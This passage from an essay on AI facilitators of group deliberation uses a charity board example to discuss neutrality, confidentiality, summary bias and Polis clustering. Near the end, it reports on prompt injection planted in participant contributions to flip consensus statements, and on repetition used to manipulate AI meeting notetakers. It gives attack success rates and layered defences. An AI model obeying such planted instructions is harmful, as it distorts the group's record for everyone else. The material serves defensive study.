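| Conflicts of interest | Discuss conflicts and personal bias with clients before starting | Look for conflicts, disclose them, and continue only if all parties agree |
| Confidentiality | Don't report members' individual opinions without consent | Don't pass on anything from a private session without the speaker's consent |
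| Taking on another role | Explain the change before offering knowledge the group needs and lacks | Explain the implications and get the parties' consent |

Mediators must also withdraw if a conflict of interest might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation, even when every party wants them to stay.

The facilitator isn't in breach merely because the chief executive pays for it. Mediators may accept unequal fees from the parties if they remain impartial, but shouldn't accept a fee that depends on the result. By the same reasoning, a software supplier that earned a bonus whenever a board reached agreement would be a poor choice. An ombuds, an official who hears complaints inside an organisation, is in a similar position to a facilitator paid by the convenor. The International Ombudsman Association expects its members to be as independent as possible within the organisation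 they serve, to stay unaligned, and to keep what people tell them strictly confidential.

Rules on conflicts of interest are harder to apply to AI. INIFAC's *INIAC Code of Ethics* (2022) requires the facilitators it certifies to tell clients immediately about anything that may influence their judgment. An AI system often can't do this unless the convenor tells it who is paying and whether whoever wrote its instructions has a stake in the outcome. Some conflicts are also unavoidable, since every model has a developer. If the board were choosing between AI suppliers, the facilitator's developer might be one of the bidders. A draft code for mediators from the International Mediation Institute (2024) allows them to mitigate a conflict they can't avoid, and here the board could use a model from a company that isn't bidding.

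### Requests to tilt the discussion or the record

Suppose the chief executive also instructs the facilitator to help the board see that the new site is the best choice. The facilitator could comply quietly, argue for the site openly, or refuse. Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules it might well comply, because a developer can override the objectivity default. The professional codes forbid this, and they give the better answer. Board members know to discount a speech by the chief executive, but they assume that a facilitator's summary is impartial.

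The facilitator should refuse the nudge and offer to present the chief executive's argument under the chief executive's name, with the same space and fact-checking as any other. The convenor can still limit the discussion, for instance by ruling out anything that costs more than £200,000. The facilitator can tell a limit from a nudge by asking whether the instruction would still work if the chief executive read it aloud to the board, as a budget limit would and a request to subtly emphasise the site's advantages would not.

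If the chief executive insists, the facilitator should withdraw and tell the board that it can't act neutrally under its current instructions. A model might not do this reliably. OpenAI's rules bar its models from confirming or denying that confidential instructions exist, so members need to see the instructions before the meeting rather than depend on the model to warn them.

Pressure can also come from a participant, and it may look like a request for routine editing. For example, one board member objects that the charity can't staff a second site because three nurses have just resigned, and the vice-chair privately asks the facilitator to drop the objection from the record as off-topic. Complying would let the vice-chair use rank to control what the board remembers. But the facilitator shouldn't refuse all deletions, because the objection might mention a nurse's illness, or the member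 who raised it might want to withdraw it.

Members should be able to correct or withdraw their own statements, but only the whole board should be able to strike a statement as irrelevant. The facilitator should therefore keep the objection and offer to record the vice-chair's reply beside it. It should remove private medical details but leave a visible note that it has done so. If the objector fears the vice-chair's reaction, the facilitator can keep the reason in the record and omit the objector's name.

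### A false figure

When a member tells the board that the site's rent is £40,000 but the written offer lists £60,000, the facilitator should correct the figure beside the original statement, as it would for any option, though it still has to choose how. If it said nothing, the board could vote on a budget with the wrong rent. If it also copied £40,000 into its summary without comment, it would come close to breaking the mediators' rule against knowingly misrepresenting a material fact.

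Speaking to the member privately first would save them embarrassment, and in a written consultation that runs for a week, the delay does little harm. In a live meeting, other members may rely on the wrong figure within minutes, so the facilitator should ask openly, "The written offer lists £60,000. Is there a newer figure?" A question is better than a correction because the member may have negotiated a lower rent that morning. It also doesn't require the facilitator to decide whether the member made a mistake or lied.

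The case is harder if the correct figure appears only in a file that the chief executive gave the AI in confidence. OpenAI's rules treat such material as private by default. The AI should ask the chief executive for permission to share it. Meanwhile, it can label every figure in the summary as confirmed by a shared document or unconfirmed. Labelling only the rent would hint at what the file contains.

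### A fact told in private

Suppose a member privately tells the facilitator that the site's landlord plans to sell the building. The board needs to know this, but if the facilitator shares the news, members will stop confiding in it, and the next such fact may never reach it.

The *Model Standards* forbid mediators to convey private information "directly or indirectly" without consent. The word "indirectly" rules out the compromise of asking the whole board whether anyone has checked the landlord's plans. The facilitator could ask about ownership only if it had already planned to ask the same question about every property.

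The facilitator should go back to the member, explain why the fact matters, and offer choices. The member could raise it personally, let the facilitator pass it on anonymously, or point to a document that anyone could find. The facilitator should also warn the member that anonymity may be weak. If only two people on the board know the landlord, the others will probably guess the source.

If the member still refuses, the facilitator should keep the confidence unless an exception it announced at the start applies, such as a legal duty to report. But it must not write that "nobody has concerns about the lease". It can truthfully label its summary as covering only the shared discussion, without revealing the member's concern.

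These promises depend on how the software works. If a model has read the private message, the message may influence its summary even if the summary doesn't repeat it. Running private conversations in separate sessions is safer, because the session that writes the group's summary never receives the secret. The convenor also shouldn't have access to the logs of private messages, because the facilitator can't keep its promise if the chief executive can read them.

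### When the group asks what the AI would choose

Suppose that after an hour of argument, a member asks the facilitator which option it would pick. One reason to decline is that its answer may carry more weight than it deserves. It has just summarised everyone's views, so it can seem to know more than any member, although it knows only what it has heard from them and read in its documents. Another is that if it picks the reserve, supporters of the new site will read every later summary as advocacy, and they may be right. A third reason is that the facilitator won't have to live with the result.

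The facilitator also has a good case for answering. Any member can ask a chatbot the same question on their phone. If three do, AI advice enters the discussion without the others being able to examine it. An open answer lets all twelve examine and criticise the same reasoning. The facilitator may also have noticed something useful, such as a way to build the reserve first and open the site later. And if it already leans towards one option, saying so lets members check its summaries for bias.

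The Yale experiment with partisan moderators couldn't show whether a stated preference sways people beyond the effect of the reasons given for it. The cautious default is therefore for the AI system to present the best case for each option without saying which it prefers.

Developers' rules take a similar approach to personal and moral questions. OpenAI says its model should help someone decide whether to end a relationship without deciding for them. Anthropic allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one. Neither example closely resembles a decision about a charity's budget, and an assistant with no special instructions may recommend an option.

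The facilitator should answer only if the board wants it to, since one curious member can't decide for the other eleven. Members should write down their own rankings first, so they can see afterwards whether the answer changed them. The facilitator should then say that it is stepping out of its role and give its view with the assumptions behind it. For example, it might favour the site if the board expects the site to fill within a year, and the reserve otherwise. It should add the strongest objection to its view and tell the board when it returns to facilitating.

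The board would do better to ask a separate AI system for its opinion, preferably one from another developer, so that the system keeping the record never says which option it prefers. Mediators need the parties' consent before taking on another role. On this board, that rule would give every member a veto, which is reasonable if the system giving the opinion will also write the summary. A majority should be enough to consult a separate adviser, as it would be to hire a consultant.

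### A plan that would harm outsiders

Suppose the board is close to agreeing to pay for the new site by ending night nursing at its care home. Some residents could die as a result, and none of them is in the room. Stulberg's view that a mediator isn't responsible for the outcome is hardest to defend here. But almost every choice hurts someone, and a facilitator that objected to every harm would be steering the board with its own values. Choosing the site over a pay rise hurts staff, for example, and it is the board's job to weigh that.

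The facilitator can start by asking, as it does about every option, who would be worse off and whether the board has heard from them. The International Association of Facilitators likewise asks its members to try to have all relevant stakeholders represented and involved. If the answers show that grave harm is likely to people who have no say, the facilitator should step out of its role and state the danger plainly, with its evidence. It should suggest that the board postpone the decision until it has consulted the residents and a clinician.

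If the board goes ahead anyway, the facilitator should refuse to draft the plan and explain why. Mediators may likewise postpone, withdraw from or end a mediation that someone is using to further a crime. The facilitator shouldn't contact the regulator or the press on its own, because it may have misunderstood the plan, or someone may have fed it a false transcript to provoke a report. OpenAI's October 2025 rules bar the model from whistleblowing, and Anthropic's constitution basically rules out doing so without authorisation, at least for now. This restraint means that a board could carry out a dangerous plan if all its members stay silent. A convenor can reduce that risk by giving members the name of an outside person they can take concerns to.

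### What to disclose at the start

Members need to know who configured the facilitator, what its goal is, what it records and how to contest what it does. The opening notice for the charity board could read as follows.

> The chief executive, who favours the new site, configured this facilitator. Its goal is to help the board choose between three options, and it has no instructions to favour any of them. The board papers contain its full instructions and name the company that made the model. The facilitator records everything in the shared channel and deletes the record after 90 days. It won't pass on private messages without your consent unless the law requires it, and the chief executive can't read them. It won't give its own view unless the board asks. You can dispute a summary with the board secretary, who can correct it or switch the facilitator off.

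The convenor has to arrange this openness, because OpenAI's models keep a developer's instructions private by default. Publishing the instructions in the board papers is better than letting members question the AI about them, since members can't check its answers. The chief executive should also announce any change made to the instructions during the process, as mediators must disclose a newly discovered conflict of interest as quickly as practicable.

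Someone other than the convenor should handle complaints. Otherwise, a member who suspects the chief executive of tilting the summary would have to complain to the chief executive. If the convenor's stake is very large, for example if the chief executive's job depends on the new site, disclosing it isn't enough and someone else should configure the facilitator.

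## Summarising what participants said

Members can properly dispute a summary only if they can see how the facilitator got from their remarks to the sentences in it. The facilitator splits contributions into claims and reasons, merges duplicates, chooses what to keep and writes the draft. It can bias the result at any of these four steps without writing anything false. It then links each sentence to its sources and returns the draft for correction.

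Suppose the charity's board makes six remarks about its three options.

| Speaker's first choice | Remark |
|---|---|
| New site | "Sixty people are on our waiting list, and the new site could take 25 of them." |
| New site | "The rent is £60,000, which we can afford if the site fills within a year." |
| Staff pay | "Three nurses have just resigned, and two of them blamed pay." |
| Staff pay | "We can't staff the home we have, so the site comes last for me." |
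| Reserve | "We have six weeks' running costs in the bank. If one grant comes late, we can't pay wages." |
| Reserve | "I'd back the site once we have three months' costs saved." |

One facilitator might write:

> The new site got five of the twelve first choices, the most of any option. It could take 25 people off the waiting list, and someone who supports the reserve would back it once savings allow. Others raised concerns about staffing and finances.

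Another might write:

> Seven of twelve members would fund something else before the new site. Three nurses have just resigned, two over pay, and the charity has only six weeks' running costs in the bank. Supporters of the site mentioned the waiting list.

Both summaries are accurate, but a member who had missed the meeting might draw different conclusions from them. The first gives the number of people who supported the site and refers to three resignations and a low bank balance only as "concerns", so the member might think the board had nearly agreed on the site. The second gives the number who didn't support it and mentions the waiting list but not the 25 places, so the member might think the site was reckless.

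### Splitting and merging

The fourth remark contains a claim (the charity can't staff its existing home), a preference (the site comes last) and the reasoning that connects them. A facilitator that files it under "prefers staff pay" loses the objection to the site. The fifth remark supports the reserve because wages might go unpaid, a reason that could also sway people who care about staff pay. They may never see it if the facilitator files each reason only under its speaker's favourite option.

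Software can also discard material before it reaches the language model. *Traceable by Design* (Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts topics and supporting quotations from 4,322 responses to a European Commission consultation on consumer protection. For PDF responses, a formula first scores each paragraph, adding points for length and for the proportion of letters, and deducting points for digits. The system usually withholds paragraphs that score below 0.5 from the model, but it logs what it skips. The formula works well on ordinary prose but less well on tables and itemised recommendations, so a treasurer's table of cash balances is more likely to be left out than a paragraph expressing enthusiasm.

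A minimum comment length can do similar damage. *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (Yan, Krupnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes VoicesView, a tool that summarises public comments at city council meetings in Ann Arbor and Seattle. The tool ignores comments under 200 characters to filter out remarks such as "Can you hear me now?" This rule excludes 279 of 2,218 comments, about one in eight, and would exclude all six of the board's remarks. VoicesView also relies on automatic transcripts, and Yan and colleagues note that speech recognition makes more errors with Black speakers than with white speakers.

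Merging duplicates saves space but can erase differences in strength. The consultation system produced 1,458 topic labels beyond the seven its designers had given it, and Bertaglia and colleagues reduced them to 224. Near-duplicates included "Payment Processor Censorship" and "Payment Processor Pressure", which may describe the same events. But censorship is a more serious charge than pressure, and a merged label can use only one of the words. The extra labels were still useful, because the original seven would have missed concerns such as age verification and digital ownership.

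In the board example, merging the two remarks about nurses and staffing too early produces the first summary's phrase "concerns about staffing". It is safer to merge contributions only when both the claim and the reason match, and to record how many people made each one.

### Choosing what to keep

A summary of thousands of comments has to leave most of them out, and automatic selection can badly distort the balance of topics. *Explanation Systems for Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting* (2026) reports an experiment in which latent semantic analysis, an older statistical method, picked ten statements to represent a large collection. Statements on infrastructure and transit made up 21 percent of the collection, but none were picked. Urban planning and the environment made up 16 percent and got five of the ten places, and education and youth made up 9 percent and got three.

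One remedy is a quota for views. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) discusses balanced justified representation, a rule under which each selected statement should represent roughly the same number of participants. If the facilitator picked six statements for the board, each would represent about two members. A quota would have given transit a place, but it doesn't prevent repetition, since two of the six statements could be about the waiting list. The facilitator also needs a separate rule to preserve facts that only one member knows, such as keeping any reason that nobody else gave if it could change the decision.

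It also matters whether the omissions favour one option. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had two AI models summarise 200 decisions of Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court. They gave the models either no role or the role of a judge, a prosecutor or a lawyer for one side. They listed the facts in each decision and labelled each fact as favourable, unfavourable or neutral to one party. A summary's score was the share of the favourable facts it included minus the share of the unfavourable facts it included.

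The summaries tended to favour the assigned role even when the instructions asked for balance. The effect may be modest. In a preliminary check, an AI grader rated the private lawyers' and defence lawyers' summaries only about half a point more biased than the judges' on a ten-point scale. Lawyers are also supposed to take a side, and both models are now old. But a facilitator's summaries could favour one side in the same way if its instructions mention that the chief executive wants the new site.

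The same score separates the board's two summaries. The 25 places and the reserve supporter's conditional backing favour the site, while the resignations and the bank balance count against it. The first summary includes both favourable facts and neither unfavourable one, so it scores 1. The second includes both unfavourable facts and, on a strict reading, neither favourable one, so it scores −1. If the checker counts the bare mention of the waiting list as one of the favourable facts, the second scores −0.5, so the result depends partly on what the checker counts as including a fact.

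### Counting words

A simpler check compares each option's share of the words with its share of the members. If $m_i$ is the share of members who put option $i$ first and $w_i$ is its share of the words, the mismatch is

$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |w_i - m_i|.$$

Suppose a 120-word summary gives the site 70 words, staff pay 35 and the reserve 15.

| Option | Share of members | Share of words | Difference |
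|---|---|---|---|
| New site | 41.7% | 58.3% | +16.7 points |
| Staff pay | 33.3% | 29.2% | −4.2 points |
| Reserve | 25.0% | 12.5% | −12.5 points |

The absolute differences add up to about 33 percentage points, and half of that gives $D \approx 0.17$. This is the share of the text that would have to move to make the space proportional. Here, 20 of the 120 words would move from the site, 5 to staff pay and 15 to the reserve. If we count statements instead of words, $D$ is at least 0.55 for the ten statements in the latent semantic analysis experiment.

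The measure assumes that proportional space is ideal. *WARP* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge that make the same assumption and describe giving a 10 percent minority the same weight as a 70 percent majority as misleading. But *When Bigger Isn't Better* (2026), a study of news summaries, accepts equal coverage as a separate standard of fairness, and a summary that gave each of the board's options forty words would score 0.08. A convenor should therefore treat a high score as a reason to recheck the summary, not as proof of bias.

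A low score proves little either. The facilitator could spend its 15 words on the reserve in either of these ways:

> Three members want a reserve because one late grant would leave staff without their wages.

> Three members said they would feel more comfortable if the charity kept the money back.

Both sentences have 15 words, but the second replaces a reason with a feeling. The measure also can't detect when a summary omits one of a camp's points. For example, the site's 70 words could all be about the waiting list and leave out the condition attached to the rent.

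### Wording

Language models often smooth over disagreement when they write summaries. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to prevent this by working out what the group thinks before the model writes. The system records each film critic's verdict on aspects such as plot and pacing, then calculates the set of verdicts that disagrees least with the critics taken together. A language model then turns that set into prose. With this method, weaker models handled disagreement about as well as stronger ones. Without it, GPT-5 could still produce reasonable summaries, but smaller or differently trained models did much worse.

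When summarising a board's views, the facilitator should first settle the counts and reasons, then have the model word them without changing them. Choosing whichever answer conflicts with the fewest members would hide disagreement. On whether to fund the site first, "yes" conflicts with seven members and "no" with five, so the system would choose "no" and leave the site's five supporters out of the summary.

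Some framing is easy to remove. In the second board summary, the facilitator added the word "only" to the member's "six weeks", which makes it a judgement. The summary also uses "mentioned" for what the site's supporters said but presents the resignations as fact. It would help to use the same verbs for every camp and to quote strong phrases such as "comes last for me". In a small group, counts are also clearer than percentages, because "25 percent of the board" sounds like more than three people.

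### How well models represent minority views

The most thorough test of AI summaries of public deliberation is DeliberationBank, a dataset introduced in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025). Three hundred people in the United States answered each of ten questions, giving 3,000 written opinions. Five questions asked for a position, such as whether the Trump administration's tariffs would do good or harm, and five were open, such as "How has AI changed your life?"

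Five models then wrote 750 summaries from samples of these opinions. A separate group of 4,500 people, six per summary, each wrote their own opinion and rated one summary from 1 to 5 on four dimensions: representativeness (how far it reflected the rater's own perspective), informativeness, neutrality and policy approval (whether the rater would want policymakers to use it). Each person also compared that summary with another on the same dimensions.

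To avoid needing new human raters for every summary, the researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on 3,600 of these annotations and tested it on the other 900. Its scores correlated at about 0.48 with the human ones, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. The best general-purpose model in the main comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached only about 0.20. GPT-5 did better when given five worked examples, but its 0.37 on representativeness was still below DeliberationJudge's 0.47.

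The trained judge's advantage depends on the topic being familiar. On two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible work, its correlations with human ratings fell to between 0.05 and 0.23. It would therefore be little use for checking a summary of a charity's budget debate. The same weakness is a problem if a developer uses such a judge as a training signal, as a later section discusses.

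DeliberationJudge then scored summaries by 18 models. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models' average scores ranged from 0.550 for the smallest model to 0.622 for GPT-5 Mini. Scores improved as the models received more opinions, up to about 100, and then levelled off.

The researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of the tariff and AI questions to see how minority views fared. They identified minorities in two ways. Some participants answered yes when asked whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country. Software identified others as statistical outliers because their responses were among the most unusual tenth of those with the same stance or topic.

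| Group | Representativeness gap on tariffs | Representativeness gap on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Self-declared minority | Up to 0.08 | About 0.02 |
| Statistical outliers | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Random groups | 0.001–0.002 | 0.001–0.002 |

On the human raters' five-point scale, 0.08 is about two-thirds of a point and 0.02 about a sixth. Switching models would hardly have helped, because the outliers' gap over all ten questions was between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. But all 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

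The two methods found mostly different people. Of the people found by either method, only about 9 percent on tariffs and 10 percent on AI were found by both. One person who claimed to be in the minority was unsure about tariffs and wanted more data, but many others had written the same. One outlier, who used AI to help ferment kombucha, didn't feel unusual. To protect minority views, a facilitator should therefore ask members whether they feel outnumbered and also look for unusual reasons itself.

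The gaps come from the trained judge's predicted scores, not human ratings. A judge that learned from typical opinions might give hesitant or unusual ones lower scores whatever the summary contained. The random groups rule out group size as the explanation for the gaps, but not this bias in the judge. Models probably underrepresent these views, but it is uncertain by how much.

The evidence that the order of comments biases a summary is also weaker than later accounts suggest. The DeliberationBank paper's results show no meaningful order effect, although its introduction lists order bias among the findings and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* repeats the claim. The paper's appendix describes a test of GPT-5 Mini and a Qwen model on lists of 500 and 1,000 comments, in which a comment's position made no consistent difference to how well the summary represented it. The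 test used only two models and an imperfect judge, so it doesn't rule out an order effect, and it is still worth shuffling the contributions and summarising them again.

### Source links and corrections

A source link lets members compare a sentence in the summary with the remark it is based on. *Disentangling Threads* (2026) reports that people who used AI to analyse online forums wanted to check its summaries and tags against the original comments. The European consultation system requires an exact quotation for every topic. Of 20,951 quotations, 99.1 percent matched their sources and nearly 200 did not. A match proves that somebody wrote the words, but not that the quotation supports the topic. Bertaglia and colleagues had not yet systematically evaluated the quality of the topics.

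VoicesView links each claim in its summaries to the original comment and to a video of the person speaking. Yan and colleagues surveyed 72 residents before and after they used it. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28 to 46 percent, although they had only read other people's comments. This result measures whether residents felt heard, so it doesn't test whether the summaries were faithful to what people said. Noveck warns in the Reboot Democracy essay that consultation with no connection to action risks becoming a performance.

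The study also had no comparison group. The share of residents who knew their city's rule on public comment rose from 53 to 74 percent, but the first survey had shown them the right answer as soon as they responded. They may have learned something from the tool, but the survey alone could explain the increase.

Links from the summary back to the remarks also can't show what the summary left out. Every sentence in the first board summary could link correctly to a remark, and the summary would still omit the three resignations. The facilitator should therefore list every claim participants made, with either the summary sentence that includes it or the reason for leaving it out. The consultation system's log of skipped paragraphs is a partial version of this list.

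These reverse links make correction much easier. Each member can receive a private page that shows their own claims beside the sentences that represent them. The facilitator then asks whether the sentences get the meaning and strength right and whether anything is missing. The member who ranked the site last would see "concerns about staffing" and could ask for something stronger.

The facilitator could also ask members to rate how well the draft reflects their view, as DeliberationBank did, although its raters were judging summaries of other people's opinions. The lowest rating matters more than the average. If eleven members give a five and one gives a one, the average is still 4.7, even though the draft may have left out that one member's point.

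There is little direct evidence on how well such corrections work. The Habermas Machine's revised statements show that participants' criticism can change a draft, but they don't show that participants notice omissions. The facilitator should also mark what changed between drafts, because a participant can use a "correction" to add a new argument after the others have finished.

### Participants who write for the summariser

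Once people know that a summary will reach the decision-makers, some will try to influence it, for example by flooding the consultation with comments. In 2025 Southern California's air regulator considered surcharges on gas water heaters and furnaces. More than 20,000 comments against the proposal came from CiviClick, an AI-powered advocacy platform, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation (republished by Government Technology). When the regulator's staff contacted a sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they hadn't sent a comment, according to CleanTechnica (2026).

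The regulator's board rejected the measures by 7 votes to 5. The comments may have contributed, but the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that a US attorney had also warned the board of a legal challenge. None of these reports mentions an AI summariser, but the comments could easily have skewed the summary if one had been used and had treated frequency as a sign of importance.

The best defence is to count verified people instead of messages, and to show identical letters as one argument with the number of senders beside it. Deleting the copies would go too far, since real people also send form letters. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) notes that such letters make up most of the comments on major US regulations. Agencies cope by prioritising sophisticated parties whose objections could lead to lawsuits, so a summary that reports each form letter once, with its number of senders,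 might be fairer than what agencies do now.

In a meeting, one person can seek a similar advantage through repetition. Evron and Schneier (2025), in *Manipulating the Meeting Notetaker*, expect people to tailor what they say to the AI that takes the notes by repeating points, timing their remarks and using phrases such as "key takeaway" that match the headings in its output. Their article is an opinion essay and doesn't measure how well this works in real meetings. Splitting contributions into claims should remove much of the advantage, because a point that one member makes five times still counts as one claim from one member.

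Evron and Schneier suggest giving less weight to repeated content, but some of their other defences would work badly for a board. Weighting remarks by the speaker's role would favour the chair, and preferring "consensus over fervor" would disadvantage a lone objector with a good reason.

A participant can also hide an instruction to the AI inside a contribution. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested this on seven fairly small models, using opinions from a British deliberation experiment. Each test replaced one person's opinion with an instruction and checked whether this changed the stance of the model's consensus statement.

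The attack was most effective on evenly split groups. When it pushed for agreement, 79 percent of statements with no clear position switched to agreement, compared with 58 percent of those that had expressed disagreement. Blunt commands worked better than emotional appeals or invented statistics, which suggests that the attacks worked more as instructions than as persuasion.

For one model, Llama 3.1 8B, Gudiño-Rosero added defences in layers.

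| Defences in place | Statements that changed stance |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| A detector that deletes suspected instructions | 47.7% |
| The detector, plus reducing each opinion to a stance and a list of reasons | 41.6% |
| Both of these, plus training the model to tally stances before writing | 20.2% |

The detector caught more than 99 percent of the planted instructions, so few of the remaining changes can have come from instructions reaching the model. The model's poor counting is a likelier cause, which would explain why training it to tally helped most. The full set of defences also harmed honest participants, changing the stance of about 15 percent of statements when there was no attack. Gudiño-Rosero also warns that attackers can study any published detector and write instructions that evade it.

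The tally training also taught the model to follow a majority rule. That may suit a consensus statement, but a summary must also include the minority's views. On a board of twelve, members who can read the original contributions have a good chance of spotting a command themselves. If the facilitator withholds a contribution, it should say so in the summary, so that the author can appeal to the board secretary if the detector was wrong.

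## Grouping views into clusters

Before a facilitator can summarise hundreds of contributions, it has to sort them. It can group people by how they vote, which shows who sides with whom but not why. On the charity's board, one such group might contain the five supporters of the new site, who vote alike on rent, demand and staffing. The facilitator can also group statements by what they mean, which shows what people talked about but not whether they agreed. A "staffing" theme might hold both the complaint that the charity can't staff its existing home and a reply that a new building would attract nurses.

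### How Polis groups people

Polis, the platform vTaiwan uses, groups people by their votes alone, without language processing. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) describe the method in *Polis*. It starts with a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. An agreement counts as +1, a disagreement as −1 and a pass as 0.

Few participants see every statement, so the table has gaps. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. If two people agreed and one disagreed, the average is one-third, and someone who never saw the statement counts as leaning slightly towards it. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, objects that this attributes attitudes to people who never expressed them. The gaps can make up most of the table. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations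 and found that the median participant voted on 93 percent of the statements in conversations that had few, but on only 15 percent in open-ended ones. Polis generally drops anyone who cast fewer than seven votes.

With 100 statements, each participant is a point in a space of 100 dimensions. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the two directions in which the votes vary most and uses them to plot everyone on a flat map. People who cast few votes land near the centre because their missing votes are filled in with averages. Polis moves them outwards by a factor of $\sqrt{C/C_p}$, where $C$ is the number of statements and $C_p$ is the number that person voted on. Someone who voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the adjustment. Small and colleagues acknowledge that this can move people too far out early on, because the software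 tends to show the more divisive statements first.

Flattening the space to two dimensions also discards information. In vTaiwan's consultation on Uber, the analysis included 1,238 participants. The main dimension ran from opponents of the company to its supporters and captured 22 percent of the variation in votes, and the second captured 6.2 percent. Polis therefore formed its groups from a map that left out almost 72 percent of the variation. Two people with the same view of Uber could appear close together on the map however much they disagreed about other things.

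The grouping itself uses k-means, an algorithm that places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats until nothing changes. Polis does this with 100 small clusters to save computing time, then combines those into two, three, four or five groups. To choose among these, it uses the silhouette coefficient. For a single point on the map,

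$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)},$$

where $a$ is the average distance to the rest of its own group and $b$ the average distance to the nearest other group. A value near 1 means the point clearly belongs where it is, and a value near 0 means it could belong to either group. Polis picks the number of groups with the best coefficient, but switches only after that number has won four updates in a row.

Polis always divides participants into at least two groups, even if their views don't form distinct clusters. A convenor who reads "the public splits into two camps" should therefore know that the camps may not be distinct.

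Polis then looks for statements typical of each group. It estimates the chance that a member of group $g$ agrees with a statement as

$$P_g = \frac{\text{agreements in } g + 1}{\text{votes in } g + 2},$$

and divides this by the same estimate for everyone else. The added 1 and 2 put the estimate at one-half when nobody has voted. Polis also weights the ratio by how unlikely the difference is to be chance. It tries to describe a group by what it agrees with, and turns to disagreements only if it finds no suitable agreement. A group united mainly by opposition to the new site could therefore appear under some milder statement that its members happen to like.

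### Scoring common ground

To find common ground, Polis multiplies the estimates for all the groups:

$$\text{consensus score} = \prod_g \frac{\text{agreements in } g + 1}{\text{votes in } g + 2}.$$

*Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that develops Polis, explains that the score is meant to prevent a tyranny of the majority. Even one small group united against a statement can keep that statement's score low.

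Suppose the charity's board votes on two statements. X is "We should open the new site once we have three months' costs saved." Y is "We should find out why nurses are leaving before we commit to anything." Nine of the twelve members agree with each. The software puts the eight supporters of the site and the reserve in one group and the four supporters of staff pay in another. All eight in the larger group agree with X, but only one of the four does. Y gets six of the eight and three of the four. The scores are

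$$X: \frac{9}{10}\times\frac{2}{6} = 0.30, \qquad Y: \frac{7}{10}\times\frac{4}{6} \approx 0.47.$$

Y looks like common ground, while X looks like one camp's view. If the whole board were treated as one group, both would score $10/14$, or 0.71. Other groupings give different results with the same votes on X and Y.

| Grouping of the board | Score for X | Score for Y |
|---|---|---|
| One group of 12 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
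| Groups of 8 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Groups of 6 and 6 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Groups of 5, 4 and 3, by first choice | 0.23 | 0.29 |

The third row assumes that votes on other matters, such as borrowing, had divided the board in half. X's three opponents are spread over both halves, while Y's three opponents are all in one. X then scores higher than Y. The last row assumes that one supporter of the site and one supporter of the reserve reject Y. So both the number of groups and who is in them affect which statement the facilitator would present as shared. The developers say that the score "can vary significantly" with the groups chosen.

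Scores also fall as the number of groups increases. A statement that all twelve members support scores 0.93 with one group, 0.75 with groups of eight and four, and 0.58 with three groups of four. A facilitator can compare statements within one grouping, but a statement's score may fall from one week to the next only because the software has divided the members into more groups.

The score gives people in small groups more influence. One more person agreeing with Y would raise Y's score by 25 percent if they were in the group of four, but by 14 percent if they were in the group of eight. Other tools are openly designed this way. Chorus Labs' *Groups and consensus*, for example, explains that groups count equally whatever their size. This protects a minority only if the software identifies it as a group, so three members who share an unusual worry but vote with the majority on everything else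 get no protection.

The board is only an illustration, since Small and colleagues say the method needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements.

### What shapes the groups before and after the vote

The convenor influences the groups before anyone votes. In Gelauff's conversations, the median convenor wrote 23 statements in advance, and moderators rejected about 45 percent of those that participants submitted. Polis ignores rejected statements when it forms groups, so a moderator who rejected every statement about pay could hide a group defined by its views on pay. Gelauff's figures don't suggest that this is common. Participants passed more often on rejected statements that had already received at least ten votes than on comparable statements, but didn't disagree with them significantly more. This pattern fits unclear or irrelevant statements better than unpopular ones.

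The order in which people see statements matters too. According to the Computational Democracy Project's *FAQ*, Polis gives priority to divisive statements because they help to form groups. But the formula also strongly favors statements that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone supported has 121 times the priority of an equally divisive one that everyone rejected. A proposal that the first few voters dislike may rarely be shown again, so the group may never learn that its members agree in rejecting it. A bug gave every statement the same priority from March 2025 to July 2026, so conversations from that period aren't strictly comparable with others.

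Gelauff also tested whether the reported groups could be reproduced. Polis updates its map as votes arrive and starts each update from the previous one, so the final grouping depends partly on the order of the votes. Gelauff recalculated the number of groups from the final votes alone and got the same number as Polis in 70 of 112 conversations, more in 33, and fewer in 9. The recalculation could not meaningfully recover who belonged to which group. Its random starting point had little effect, since six different ones gave identical results 97.8 percent of the time. Neither set of groups is necessarily better, but the statement "participants fell into two groups" is less certain than it sounds if the same votes in a different order might have produced three.

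This result also complicates an argument for preferring methods like Polis to language models. Grossi wants high-stakes public decisions to rely on algorithms whose calculations others can repeat, which is impractical with a large language model. Polis publishes its code, but its exported data doesn't include the history needed to repeat the calculation. A convenor can fix this by regrouping the final votes with a published method. Two related platforms, Agora and Finland's Voxit, have replaced the Polis engine with a separate implementation called Red Dwarf, so Gelauff's findings may not apply to them.

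### Themes from language models

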